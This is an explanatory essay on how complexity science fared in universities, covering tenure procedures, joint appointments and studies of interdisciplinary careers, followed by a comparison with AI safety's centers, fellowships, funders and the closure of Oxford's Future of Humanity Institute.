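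A qualitative geographer could fairly reply that no real bus network grows this way. The model has no landowners, elections or old railway lines, which are often what a geographer most wants to explain. Engineers were not paying much attention either. Raimbault traced the papers that cited a survey of complex systems or a survey of systems engineering, along with the papers that cited those. Of some 4,000 papers, only two traced back to both surveys. Starting from different surveys might have given a different number, but the gap is hard to dismiss entirely.

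The centers seem to have given geographers software, new methods and colleagues, but the specialty itself was already about twenty years old when SFI opened. The centers also couldn't settle the argument with other geographers. Epidemiologists had used equations for eighty years before the physicists came, so both groups agreed that forecasts were worth having, and they could soon check a forecast against a flu season. A model of how a city grows may take thirty years to check, and even a correct one would not necessarily persuade a geographer who objects to reducing a city to equations.

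## What affiliation does to researchers' careers

Most complexity scientists work in departments of other subjects, where they may need the votes of colleagues who disagree with their methods. A geographer who models cities with equations, for example, may need the support of colleagues who think equations are the wrong way to study cities.

### From the advertisement to the tenure vote

When an American physics department gets permission to hire, it forms a search committee of its own professors, who write the advertisement. If they ask for a specialist in the physics of solids, someone who models epidemics can still apply but starts at a disadvantage. The committee may receive a hundred or more applications, so it first looks for supervisors, universities and journals it recognizes. A few candidates then visit and give talks, the department votes, and a dean approves the offer.

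The tenure decision usually comes in the sixth year. The department asks senior researchers at other universities, often six or more, for letters about the candidate. She can suggest some names, but the department chooses the reviewers and normally avoids her co-authors. In a small field, this can rule out the people who best understand her work. The department's tenured physicists read the letters and vote. A college committee, the dean and the provost then review the case. They can overrule the department, but they seldom give tenure to someone the department voted against.

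Physics departments rarely have an official list of journals that count toward hiring or promotion. A researcher whose best paper is in a complexity journal has to hope that someone on the committee knows the journal.

An even split between physics and a center changes most of these steps, provided that the center has shares in posts, as Michigan's does. The details vary by university, but a typical arrangement looks like this:

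| Stage | Affiliate in physics | Professor split between physics and a center |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | Physics writes it | Both units agree on the text |
| Teaching | All for physics | Half for each |
| Meetings and committees | Physics, plus whatever she chooses to do for the center | Both units expect her |
| Referees for tenure | Physics chooses them | Both choose, from one list or two |
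| Tenure vote | Physics alone | Both vote, or the center advises physics |
| If physics votes no | She loses her job | She probably loses it too |

A researcher appointed in two units can split a four-course teaching load evenly between them, but she has to attend both units' meetings in full. If each unit meets for two hours a week, she spends four hours in meetings while a colleague in one unit spends two. Over a thirty-week teaching year, that adds up to 60 extra hours.

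A researcher whose salary is split between a physics department and a complexity center needs the approval of both. If each had a 90 percent chance of approving her and they decided independently, both would approve her only 81 percent of the time. In practice they read mostly the same letters, so the real figure would be between 81 and 90 percent. If the department rejects her and the center approves her, the center can keep her only if it finds the other half of her salary and the university lets it be her sole home.

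A split appointment does help a physicist when she comes up for tenure. Some of the people who write her report will know why an epidemic model belongs in a physicist's file, and they can explain it to the dean. If she were only an affiliate, her colleagues at the center could at most send a letter, which the physicists might ignore.

### A label with an "ambiguous reputation"

Li Vigni warns that young researchers who have spent time at a complexity institute may struggle to find a permanent job afterwards. He describes the institutes as a temporary shelter for mavericks. Outside the institutes, people who work in "sociophysics", which applies physics to social behavior, have to persuade physicists that the field contains enough physics.

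A German biophysicist whose colleagues kept "complexity" out of a project title said the label had "a kind of ambiguous reputation". A European Commission official had noticed that scientists who moved into a new discipline avoided mentioning complex systems because they were afraid of offending their new colleagues by arriving with supposedly revolutionary tools.

These interviews show that some researchers hide the label, but they are weaker evidence about jobs. Researchers may leave a word out of a grant title only to make the proposal more appealing. Li Vigni bases his warning partly on studies of other interdisciplinary fields, and he did not count how many people from complexity institutes found permanent posts. He also points out that some network specialists are among the leading figures in physics and computer science.

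### Fewer papers and more citations

The larger statistical studies concern interdisciplinary scientists in general. Several of them score a paper by the disciplines of the works it cites:

*D* = 1 − Σ *s*ᵢⱼ *p*ᵢ *p*ⱼ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of references in discipline *i*, and *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of disciplines *i* and *j*, from 0 to 1. The sum covers every pair, including each discipline paired with itself. The score is higher when a paper cites more disciplines and when those disciplines are less similar. A paper that cites only physics scores 0. If half of its references are to physics and half to public health, and the similarity of the two is 0.2, the score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.2) = 0.4. With astronomy in place of public health, and a similarity of 0.8, the score is 0.1.

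In *Prominent but Less Productive*, Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015) scored the interdisciplinarity of some 32,000 articles by 854 scientists. Each scientist belonged to one of 52 university research centers that worked with industry and had National Science Foundation funding. A rise of 0.1 in a scientist's average score was associated with about 7.7 percent fewer papers over a career and 6.9 percent more citations. A scientist at the 80th percentile of interdisciplinarity had published 24 articles with 297 citations, while one at the 20th percentile had published 26 with 253.

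Leahey and colleagues estimated that interdisciplinary work slightly reduced scientists' total citations, after allowing for the citations to papers those scientists would otherwise have written. Interdisciplinary scientists also had more papers that many people cited and more that hardly anyone did.

They then compared each scientist's more interdisciplinary years with their other years, which removes lasting differences in talent. The loss was much smaller, about 1.4 percent of a year's papers for each 0.1 increase in interdisciplinarity. Part of the career-long gap may therefore reflect the kind of person who does such work, although a year is a short time in which to see how a slow project reduces output.

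Leahey and colleagues found little sign that narrow-minded referees were to blame for the missing papers. Among 711 articles in two journals, a paper's interdisciplinarity score had no relation to how long it spent in review. Trouble communicating looked like a better explanation. In a small survey, members of interdisciplinary teams reported somewhat more difficulty understanding one another. The loss of output was smaller when the same people had worked together before. It was also smaller in the life sciences, where interdisciplinary work is common, than in electrical engineering.

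### Do centers help people or choose them well?

Leahey and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of professors at major American research universities are affiliated with a center. Members tend to be more productive than other professors, but a center that invites people who already publish a lot will have productive members even if it does nothing to increase their output.

Biancani, Dahlander and colleagues (2018), in *Superstars in the making*, tried to separate the two explanations with records from Stanford University for 1993 to 2014. They compared professors' affiliations in one year with what the professors did the next year, including their publications, grants, inventions, teaching, media mentions and awards. Both explanations were partly right. The centers attracted people who were already productive, and membership was then associated with a further increase in a broad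 range of these measures, larger than the increase for courtesy titles and joint appointments.

Comparing researchers' affiliations with their results the following year helps, but it doesn't prove that affiliation improved those results. A center may invite people just as their careers are taking off, and they would then have had a good year anyway.

Selection also depends on how researchers join. *Encouraging Innovation* (2022) found that professors who joined interdisciplinary teams with money from their own university were no more or less likely to be "superstars". By contrast, Rawlings, McFarland and colleagues found in *Streams of Thought* that among 1,007 professors, collaboration across the university grew between 1997 and 2006, but star researchers led it and the exchange of knowledge became more centralized around them.

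Leahey and colleagues studied industrial centers, which are not much like complexity centers, but their data allow a comparison over time because they include papers from the five years before and after each center opened. Joining a center did not make interdisciplinary papers any easier to produce or bring them more citations. This is compatible with the Stanford result, because a physicist can use a center to win a grant and find a good postdoc and still write ordinary physics papers.

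Joint appointments look worse than affiliation. Leahey and colleagues cite an earlier paper by three members of the Stanford team, who found that professors' output fell when they took joint appointments. The extra meetings may be part of the reason. If the Stanford results apply to complexity science, an affiliate may get more out of each hour spent on a center than a colleague with half a post there.

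### Getting hired

*Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines* (Zheng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) covers 32,977 professors who earned doctorates between 2005 and 2018 and found tenure-track posts at 355 American universities. The researchers used the same formula to score each professor's papers from around the time of the doctorate, and adjusted for the professor's university, publications and supervisor, among other things.

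An extra 0.1 lowered the odds of a post at a university in the top five percent by 11.2 percent in physics and engineering, which would reduce a 5 percent chance to about 4.5 percent. The reductions in the life and social sciences were similar, between 10.5 and 13.1 percent. Mathematics and computing, where many complexity scientists trained, had no clear penalty overall.

The penalty for being interdisciplinary fell mainly on people who applied for jobs in the field of their doctorate. Those who moved to another field faced little or none. Zheng and colleagues think that departments hire people whose research resembles their own, and professors at the top universities do less interdisciplinary work than those elsewhere. So our epidemic modeler might have a better chance in computer science than in physics, where her colleagues would compare her with other physicists.

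Moves of this kind are common. In *Interdisciplinary Faculty Hiring*, Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore (who is affiliated with SFI) traced 107,039 American professors across 116 fields and found that 37 percent worked in a different field from their doctorate. The share was 70 percent in information science, 28 percent in computer science, 24 percent in mathematics and 22 percent in economics.

Most researchers hired into a new field had not changed their subject. About 43 percent had been publishing on the new field's topics before they were hired, and another 35 percent kept working on their old field's topics. For complexity researchers, this suggests that a public health department is more likely to hire a physicist who has already written about public health than one who promises to start.

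Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore found that researchers who changed fields got their first tenure-track post an average of 1.8 years later than those who stayed, but then published 6.3 percent more papers over the next five years. This may mean that mixed training makes people better researchers, or only that departments hold them to a higher standard when hiring. If departments hire the best fifth of candidates who stayed in their field but only the best tenth of those who changed, the hires who changed fields will publish more even if the two groups of candidates were equally good. Zheng and colleagues also found that interdisciplinary hires published more in the long run. Their result is open to the same doubt because both samples leave out everyone who never got a post.

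*Slow convergence* (Berkes, Marion and colleagues, 2024) followed 154,021 researchers who earned biomedical doctorates between 1970 and 2013, including those who later stopped publishing. It measured interdisciplinarity by the share of a paper's references outside its main discipline. Half of the one percent who began as the most interdisciplinary had stopped publishing within about eight years. It took more than twenty years for half of the moderately interdisciplinary researchers to stop.

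Berkes and colleagues found that interdisciplinary papers were less likely than others to end up with very few citations, so neglect by readers probably doesn't explain why these researchers left early. Some may have left for good jobs in industry. The result also covers only an extreme group in a single area of science. Someone whose whole thesis lies between physics and sociology might be near that extreme, but a physicist who takes three courses for a complexity certificate is far from it.

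### Who gains and who pays

Tenured professors risk the least by working across disciplines. If a tenured physicist's project with an ecologist fails, the physicist has lost a year or two but still has a job. The work is no easier for them, though. Leahey and colleagues found that the loss of papers was, if anything, slightly greater for older scientists. Berkes and colleagues found that people who started out within one discipline tended to broaden later, while the most interdisciplinary beginners tended to narrow. Many researchers seem to have realized that it is safer to specialize first and broaden later.

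The timing makes this worse for an assistant professor than the averages suggest, because her output falls immediately and the extra citations come later. A loss of eight percent is about one of the twelve papers she might publish before her tenure review. Earlier research that Zheng and colleagues cite found that interdisciplinary papers are slow to gain citations. If her best paper with the economist appears in her fourth year, the physicists will vote on her tenure in her sixth, perhaps before many people have cited it.

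Women's careers may suffer more than men's. In Zheng's sample, women's average score was 0.45 and men's was 0.41. In some fields, this gap helped to hide an advantage women would otherwise have had in hiring at top universities. Leahey and colleagues found no such difference in their older and mostly male sample, so the difference may be recent or depend on the field.

Postdocs take the largest risk because their posts end whether or not the work goes well. SFI's fellowships last up to three years, but in Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore's data, researchers who changed fields waited an average of 7.1 years between the doctorate and a tenure-track post. A fellow who arrives straight from a doctorate may need another job or two before a permanent one, and each new employer will ask what kind of scientist they are.

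Crossing disciplines explains only part of these problems. In *Navigating interdisciplinary coastal research in the UK*, a survey of early-career researchers, half of the respondents had experienced a lack of jobs and 45 percent had problems with short contracts. Lack of recognition for interdisciplinary work and difficulty finding a suitable journal were among the least common complaints. Conventional postdocs also have short contracts, but they have an obvious set of departments to apply to when the contract ends.

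### What universities do about it

Universities have tried several remedies, but good evidence on them is scarce. In 2025, Zheng and colleagues still listed cluster hiring and dual appointments among the measures that researchers should examine. Even so, one can ask whether each remedy addresses a problem identified in the studies.

The simplest is a written agreement that the physicist, the department and the center sign before she starts. It can name the unit that will hold her tenure, limit her committee work to one full load, and say how the units will choose referees. It should also say what happens to her salary if one of them withdraws. This would save most of the 60 hours and prevent some unpleasant surprises. But it can't oblige anyone to vote for her, and the people who signed it may have left their posts by her sixth year.

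A mixed review committee goes further, with professors from physics, the center and perhaps public health choosing the referees together and writing a single report. If the report replaces the two separate votes, she no longer has to win both. Departments dislike giving up their vote, so the committee often only advises them, which helps her less. In its manifesto, the Complex Systems Society calls for committees to pay less attention to journals. Leahey's results suggest that committees should also make some allowance for fewer papers, because the delay seems to arise mostly in doing the research.

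In cluster hiring, a university recruits several people on one theme at about the same time and places them in different departments. Four new professors who study epidemics might go to physics, sociology, computer science and public health. Each would start with three potential collaborators. This should reduce the number of papers they lose by collaborating, since the loss is smaller for people who work together repeatedly. It may also help with later hiring, because departments with more interdisciplinary members tend to recruit more of them. But the sociologists will still decide the sociologist's tenure unless the university changes that procedure too, and if two of the four leave, each remaining member will have only one potential collaborator in the cluster.

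A young researcher can also reduce the risk without anyone's permission. Leahey and colleagues found that scientists who published in several disciplines, but kept each paper within one, were more productive than average. Our physicist could write one paper on the mathematics of networks for physicists and another on vaccination for doctors, and both groups would know how to judge her work. She would probably get tenure more easily, and might wait until afterwards to write the paper that joins the two subjects.

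## How far AI safety could follow the same path

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or the pursuit of goals their designers did not intend. Its researchers test systems for dangerous behavior, look for ways to understand and control them, and propose rules for the companies that build them.

By late 2026 AI safety had university centers, doctoral programs, fellowships and an international association, most of them no more than ten years old. None of these is a department. No published study seems to compare AI safety with complexity science, so the parallels between them are mostly inferred from their histories.

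### Centers at Berkeley and Stanford

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened in 2016 at the University of California, Berkeley, with branches at Michigan and Cornell. Its goal is for AI researchers to build provably beneficial systems that people can still control when those systems make better decisions than people do. CHAI (2022) reported nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated professors and about 30 graduate students and postdocs.

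The ten faculty members on CHAI's *Our People* page have posts in computer science or psychology at Berkeley, Cornell, Michigan and Princeton. Some entries are years out of date, but the arrangement is clearly close to Northwestern's. Serina Chang has a joint appointment, but her second post is in a program on computing and health, not in CHAI. When the psychologist Tom Griffiths moved from Berkeley to Princeton, CHAI could keep him on its list, but it presumably had no right to fill the post he left.

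Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). CHAI is part of Berkeley's AI research laboratory and is supported by gifts from independent donors, according to Russell's *Progress Report* (2023). His assistant works at CHAI but is employed by a separate charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. An outside employer can often hire faster than a university can. CHAI invited about 250 people to its tenth annual workshop, according to its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026).

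Stanford's center is larger. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Our People* page lists three faculty directors, 19 affiliated faculty, ten postdocs and visitors, and 39 graduate students. Two of the directors are professors of aeronautics and astronautics, and the third is a computer scientist.

Companies can join the Stanford Center for AI Safety for $50,000, $150,000 or $300,000 a year, according to its *Executive Overview* (2026), a brochure for prospective members. The brochure lists Torc Robotics, Accenture and NRI as company members. Even if all three paid the top rate, the center would receive $900,000 a year, or about $18,000 for each postdoc, visitor and student. That is far less than they cost, so most of their funding must come from elsewhere, such as their supervisors' grants. The center's other sponsors include the National Science Foundation, the US military's research agency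 DARPA, and two funders of work on AI risk, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute.

The same brochure lists 13 courses, all with departmental codes. An engineering department would probably teach several of them anyway, such as State Estimation and Filtering. Max Lamparth, who teaches Introduction to AI Safety, is a postdoc. If he leaves, the center will have to find another teacher, and it doesn't seem to have a permanent post to offer.

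### Doctoral students and twelve-week fellows

Britain has paid for doctoral training in AI safety much as it once did for complexity. In October 2023 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that now includes EPSRC, awarded £117 million to 12 AI training centers. One of the centers is at the University of York, according to its *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of AI experts established at York* (2023).

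York opened applications that December for the 2024–25 academic year. The full-time program lasts four years, so its first students should finish in about 2028. They come from subjects including computer science, philosophy, law, sociology and economics, according to the University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)*.

The University of York's *Applications now open for PhD in Safe AI* (2023) calls the program Britain's "first and only multidisciplinary PhD programme focused solely on the safety of artificial intelligence". The claim depends on the words "multidisciplinary" and "solely", because King's College London and Imperial College London also run the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI. That center's *PhD programme* says it concentrates on symbolic AI, in which programs reason with explicit statements that people can read and check.

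York's center began under the title "Lifelong Safety Assurance of AI-enabled Autonomous Systems" and is now called "Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems". Warwick's complexity center, by contrast, dropped the word "complexity" from its title when it needed a new grant. The comparison suggests that the term "AI safety" currently helps applicants for British public money, and that York's title could change again in the next funding competition.

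Existing complexity centers could take in AI safety too. In March 2026, for example, a student defended an alignment thesis at Florida Atlantic University's Center for Complex Systems, titled *Toward Solving Alignment Failures in General Learning Algorithms*, for a degree in complex systems and brain sciences. There is little sign yet of a wider movement. The Complex Systems Society's call for abstracts for its 2026 conference included machine learning and game theory but did not name AI safety, although Binghamton's Institute for AI and Society is one of the conference's sponsors.

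Far more people enter AI safety through short fellowships. The best known is MATS, a nonprofit program that pairs fellows with experienced researchers for ten or twelve weeks in Berkeley, London or online. In a notice for its summer 2026 program, MATS reported 446 fellows and more than 100 mentors over four years. It now runs three programs a year, according to its autumn 2026 announcement. With about 120 fellows in each, it could train about 360 people a year, roughly four-fifths as many as in its first four years combined.

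Like the Santa Fe summer school, MATS brings strangers together for a short, intense period of research, but it pays its fellows, whereas Santa Fe charges its participants. For winter 2027, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 for computing (twice that for technical projects), plus housing, meals and travel. A cohort of 120 would therefore cost more than $5 million, not counting housing or mentors. Paying fellows removes the disadvantage that students from poor universities face at Santa Fe, but a program this expensive needs generous donors every year.

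MATS also publishes figures on where its alumni work, which SFI has never done for its summer school. It reports that 75 percent of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security. In an earlier notice, it put the share at about 80 percent and said that around ten percent had co-founded AI safety startups. These are the program's own counts. The 123 respondents to a 2025 survey of MATS alumni chose to take part and were skewed toward the engaged and successful, according to an analysis of the survey. MATS also selects its fellows, and some of them would have found such jobs anyway. But most of the people it trains seem to find work in the subject they trained for, which hardly anyone with a doctorate in complexity science can expect.

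### An association, and other people's conferences

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is the nearest counterpart to the Complex Systems Society. According to the CDAC Network, a humanitarian organization that has joined IASEAI, a steering committee chaired by Russell met in May 2024, and the association became a nonprofit that November. It held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters in Paris on February 6 and 7, 2025, according to ICT4Peace, another participant. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* reports that the second conference, at UNESCO in Paris, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries.

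The association has more than 2,000 members, according to the CDAC Network. It was formed eight years after CHAI opened, whereas complexity scientists had no society of their own until twenty years after SFI was founded.

IASEAI's purpose is also more political than that of the Complex Systems Society, which wants to give its members a sense of identity. IASEAI wants governments to adopt enforceable rules for AI, and its council includes people from companies and advocacy groups as well as researchers. A policymaker might listen to IASEAI, but a tenure committee would have less reason to, because many of IASEAI's members are not academics and its scope, "ethical" AI as well as safe AI, covers many subjects.

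AI safety researchers probably have less need for their own journals than complexity scientists did. Much of their technical work suits the large machine-learning conferences, whose proceedings computer science departments already respect. A paper by a lawyer and a computer scientist is harder to place, for the same reasons as the physicist's paper on rumors.

### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

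Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), part of the Faculty of Philosophy, even though the institute had more money than most complexity centers ever get. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 as a three-year project on humanity's long-term prospects. AI safety became one of its main subjects after he began researching his book *Superintelligence*.

Anders Sandberg, who spent many years as a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He warns that his account is neither complete nor unbiased, but it is unusually frank about money.

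| Source | Dates | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Oxford Martin School, for work on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin, an insurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Individual donors | Before 2016 | £0.76 million |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

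The 2018 grant was about three times the total that the Martin School, Amlin and individual donors had previously given. It came from what was then the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history. FHI never spent much of it, because the faculty had too few administrators to handle hiring and later stopped new appointments.

FHI grew from three paid researchers besides Bostrom in its early years to about 40 staff just before the pandemic, but it still needed the philosophy faculty to appoint people and release its money. Sandberg recalls that one small grant took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Senior researchers from disciplines other than philosophy were nearly impossible to hire. Doctoral students were easier to support, and FHI paid for some in law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology.

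In 2020 the faculty froze hiring and fundraising at the Future of Humanity Institute. The institute's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Other researchers left too. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on April 16, 2024. In its farewell statement, the institute gave the same dates and blamed the closure on "administrative headwinds".

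The university said much less. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that Oxford regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. The spokesperson added that researchers elsewhere in the university would probably continue its work. *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, in the student newspaper Cherwell, quotes another statement that calls the decision "difficult" and thanks the research team. Neither statement explains what the faculty thought was wrong.

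The account of a good institute smothered by bureaucracy comes from the people who lost. Bostrom said the faculty had pressed FHI to conform, even though most of its researchers by then were not philosophers. That detail can also support the faculty's case, since a philosophy department may reasonably hesitate to be responsible for forty people whose work it can't judge.

Bostrom's reputation may have contributed to the closure. Cherwell reports that a racist email he wrote in 1996 surfaced about 15 months before the institute closed, and that he apologized. The freeze had begun almost three years before the email surfaced, so the email can't have caused it, but it may have left the institute with fewer defenders when the contracts came up for renewal.

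Sandberg accepts some of the blame. He writes that FHI put too little effort into university politics, made "serious missteps" in its dealings with other parts of Oxford, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew.

CABDyN, Oxford's complexity center, had faded a few years earlier because it had no lasting central grant, even though it had supporters in more than ten departments. FHI had such a grant but depended on the goodwill of one department. A center in FHI's position would have been safer under a body that spans many subjects, such as the college that houses Michigan's center, although a new dean might be less supportive.

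FHI's closure is a weaker argument against relying on affiliates. Most of its researchers were on contracts of two or three years, which Sandberg defends because they let the institute take chances on unusual people. He estimates that about 30 percent got an extension. FHI's contract researchers had to leave when the faculty stopped renewing contracts, whereas Russell would still be a professor of computer science if Berkeley closed CHAI, and could go on supervising students in AI safety.

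Much of the work also outlived the institute. According to FHI's farewell message, quoted in BioEdge's *Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute shuts its doors*, AI companies, government agencies, nonprofits and specialized centers now pursue topics that once struggled "at the margins of a single philosophy department". FHI's study of the risk models that insurers share passed to a collaboration with INET Oxford, which had also taken in much of CABDyN's work. A closing institute has good reason to emphasize the work that continues elsewhere, but the governance team, at least, is easy to trace.

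### What AI safety gains by spreading out

A center can start much sooner than a department, and a delay of years would be hard to accept in AI safety, where the subject changes within months. York had its grant in October 2023 and planned to have its first students within about a year. Suppose a university instead created a department of AI safety with 12 professors and hired two a year. Filling the posts would take six years. If the department waited until half were filled before admitting doctoral students, the first students would graduate seven or eight years after it opened.

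A center can also take on affiliates whom a single department would be unlikely to hire. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist affiliated with Stanford's center, helped create mental health safety tests for language models. Steve Luby, another affiliate, is a professor of medicine who studies infectious diseases and compares catastrophic risks from AI with those from pandemics and nuclear war. As affiliates, neither needs to be judged for tenure by a computer science department, which would have trouble evaluating their work.

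Some published accounts support this way of working. Sandberg says the mix of disciplines at FHI was one of its strengths, though it was hard to achieve under the faculty's rules. Ibrahim Habli, who directs York's center, argued in 2023 that people who work on safety already have methods that apply to AI, so "we don't need to reinvent the wheel". His argument favors building on older subjects such as safety engineering. It is stronger for a self-driving car, which engineers can test against a fairly clear standard, than for a system that might behave well only during tests.

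The centers could also start without agreeing on what AI safety is. CHAI works toward provably beneficial systems, York's engineers want evidence that a robot will stay safe as its surroundings change, and FHI studied threats to human survival. The founders of a department would have to decide which of these subjects its students must study and which to leave to others. Complexity science centers multiplied even though researchers in the field never settled the equivalent question.

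### Few posts, few funders and a stretched label

Complexity centers had trouble employing the people they trained, and AI safety centers have not solved that problem inside universities. When Russell retires, Berkeley's computer scientists will decide whether his successor works on AI safety. They may well choose someone who does, since the subject is prominent, but the field would be more secure if it controlled the post. Northwestern's complexity institute has the same weakness, but it has 36 members. CHAI has ten faculty, at four universities, so each departure would weaken it more.

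AI safety also has few funders. Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute both supported FHI, and both appear among the sponsors of Stanford's center. If either changed its priorities, centers in two countries could lose money in the same year. The complexity institutes that depended on European Commission grants faced a similar risk. Sandberg advises valuing long-term funding with few conditions over a large sum. FHI's £13.3 million is good evidence for this, since a large part of it was useless once hiring had stopped.

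The Stanford Center for AI Safety has more kinds of funder than FHI had, which should make it safer. But in return for company money, it promises its top-tier members a role in defining research projects. The center still makes the results public, and its director decides how to allocate the money. No leading developer of language models has joined so far. If one did, the center might find it awkward to publish a study showing that the company's product was dangerous.

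The brochure also tells companies that membership signals their "commitment to responsible AI to regulators, customers, and the public". Every tier includes displaying the member's logo. A company can therefore buy an association with AI safety for $50,000 a year without changing any of its products. This gives the public less reason to trust the label, though it does not make the research worse.

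The label "AI safety" already covers a wide range of work. Of the 39 graduate students at Stanford's center, four study navigation on or around the moon and another three study satellite positioning. Only two mention alignment in their short descriptions. A lunar rover getting lost is a real safety problem, and the center has never claimed to study only the risks from very capable AI. But counting all 39 students as working on those risks would greatly overstate the number who do.

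Dilution also has advantages. The aeronautical engineers bring methods for proving that a system will stay within safe limits, and students who work on aircraft can later apply them to AI agents. A narrower center would have had fewer members and perhaps no company sponsors. Dilution becomes a problem when a university or government sees the long membership list and concludes that it already does enough on AI safety.

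### Companies and computer science departments

AI safety differs from complexity science most in who employs its researchers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all employ safety researchers and supply mentors to MATS. A student who can't find a professorship in AI safety may therefore continue the same research at a company. The sociologists who tested whether a field can reproduce itself looked mainly at universities. AI safety can partly pass their test outside universities, because its trainees take jobs where they help train the next group.

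This makes departments less necessary, but it leaves the field dependent on firms that have a product to sell. These firms own the strongest models and decide which outsiders may examine them closely. They can also end a project or keep its results private. Tenured professors are freer to publish unfavorable findings, but they have less to study if a company refuses them access. Complexity scientists rarely had this difficulty, since anyone could study a sandpile, and anyone with a list of contacts could study a network.

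AI safety research also costs more than complexity research did. MATS's standard computing budget for two fellows over twelve weeks is $48,000, nearly what SFI paid for its whole computing cluster in 2013. A university can still start a seminar on AI safety cheaply, and work on law, policy or theory needs little equipment. Researchers who want to train large models themselves will need funding from a wealthy donor, a government or a company.

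But computer science departments are much friendlier to AI safety than physics departments were to complexity. Stanford's affiliates include seven assistant professors in computer science and engineering whose departments hired them for work in areas such as robotics and machine learning. For most of them, safety seems to be one part of a career that the department already values. Given Zheng and colleagues' hiring results for computing, a machine-learning researcher who joins a safety center probably risks less than the physicist in the earlier examples, though a philosopher or sociologist may risk just as much as the physicist.

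This acceptance took some time. Sandberg writes that FHI's researchers helped to make AI safety credible by publishing regularly at AI conferences, which they began doing partly in response to practitioners who doubted that it was a real science. He is describing his own side's success, though, and rapid progress in AI and the companies' decision to hire people to work on safety probably did at least as much to persuade the doubters. The physicists who became epidemiologists also gained acceptance largely by being useful, but it took them more than a decade.

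AI safety may not have decades to follow this path. A student who entered York's program in autumn 2024 will finish in about 2028, could become an assistant professor around 2030 and would normally come up for tenure around 2036. Only then could she vote on other people's tenure and help change what her department counts as good work. Fellowships and company jobs are much quicker, which is a good reason to use them, but they do little to put people in permanent university posts. A center that wants professors sooner will have to find researchers who are already trained and offer a department money toward their salaries, as Michigan's complexity center does.
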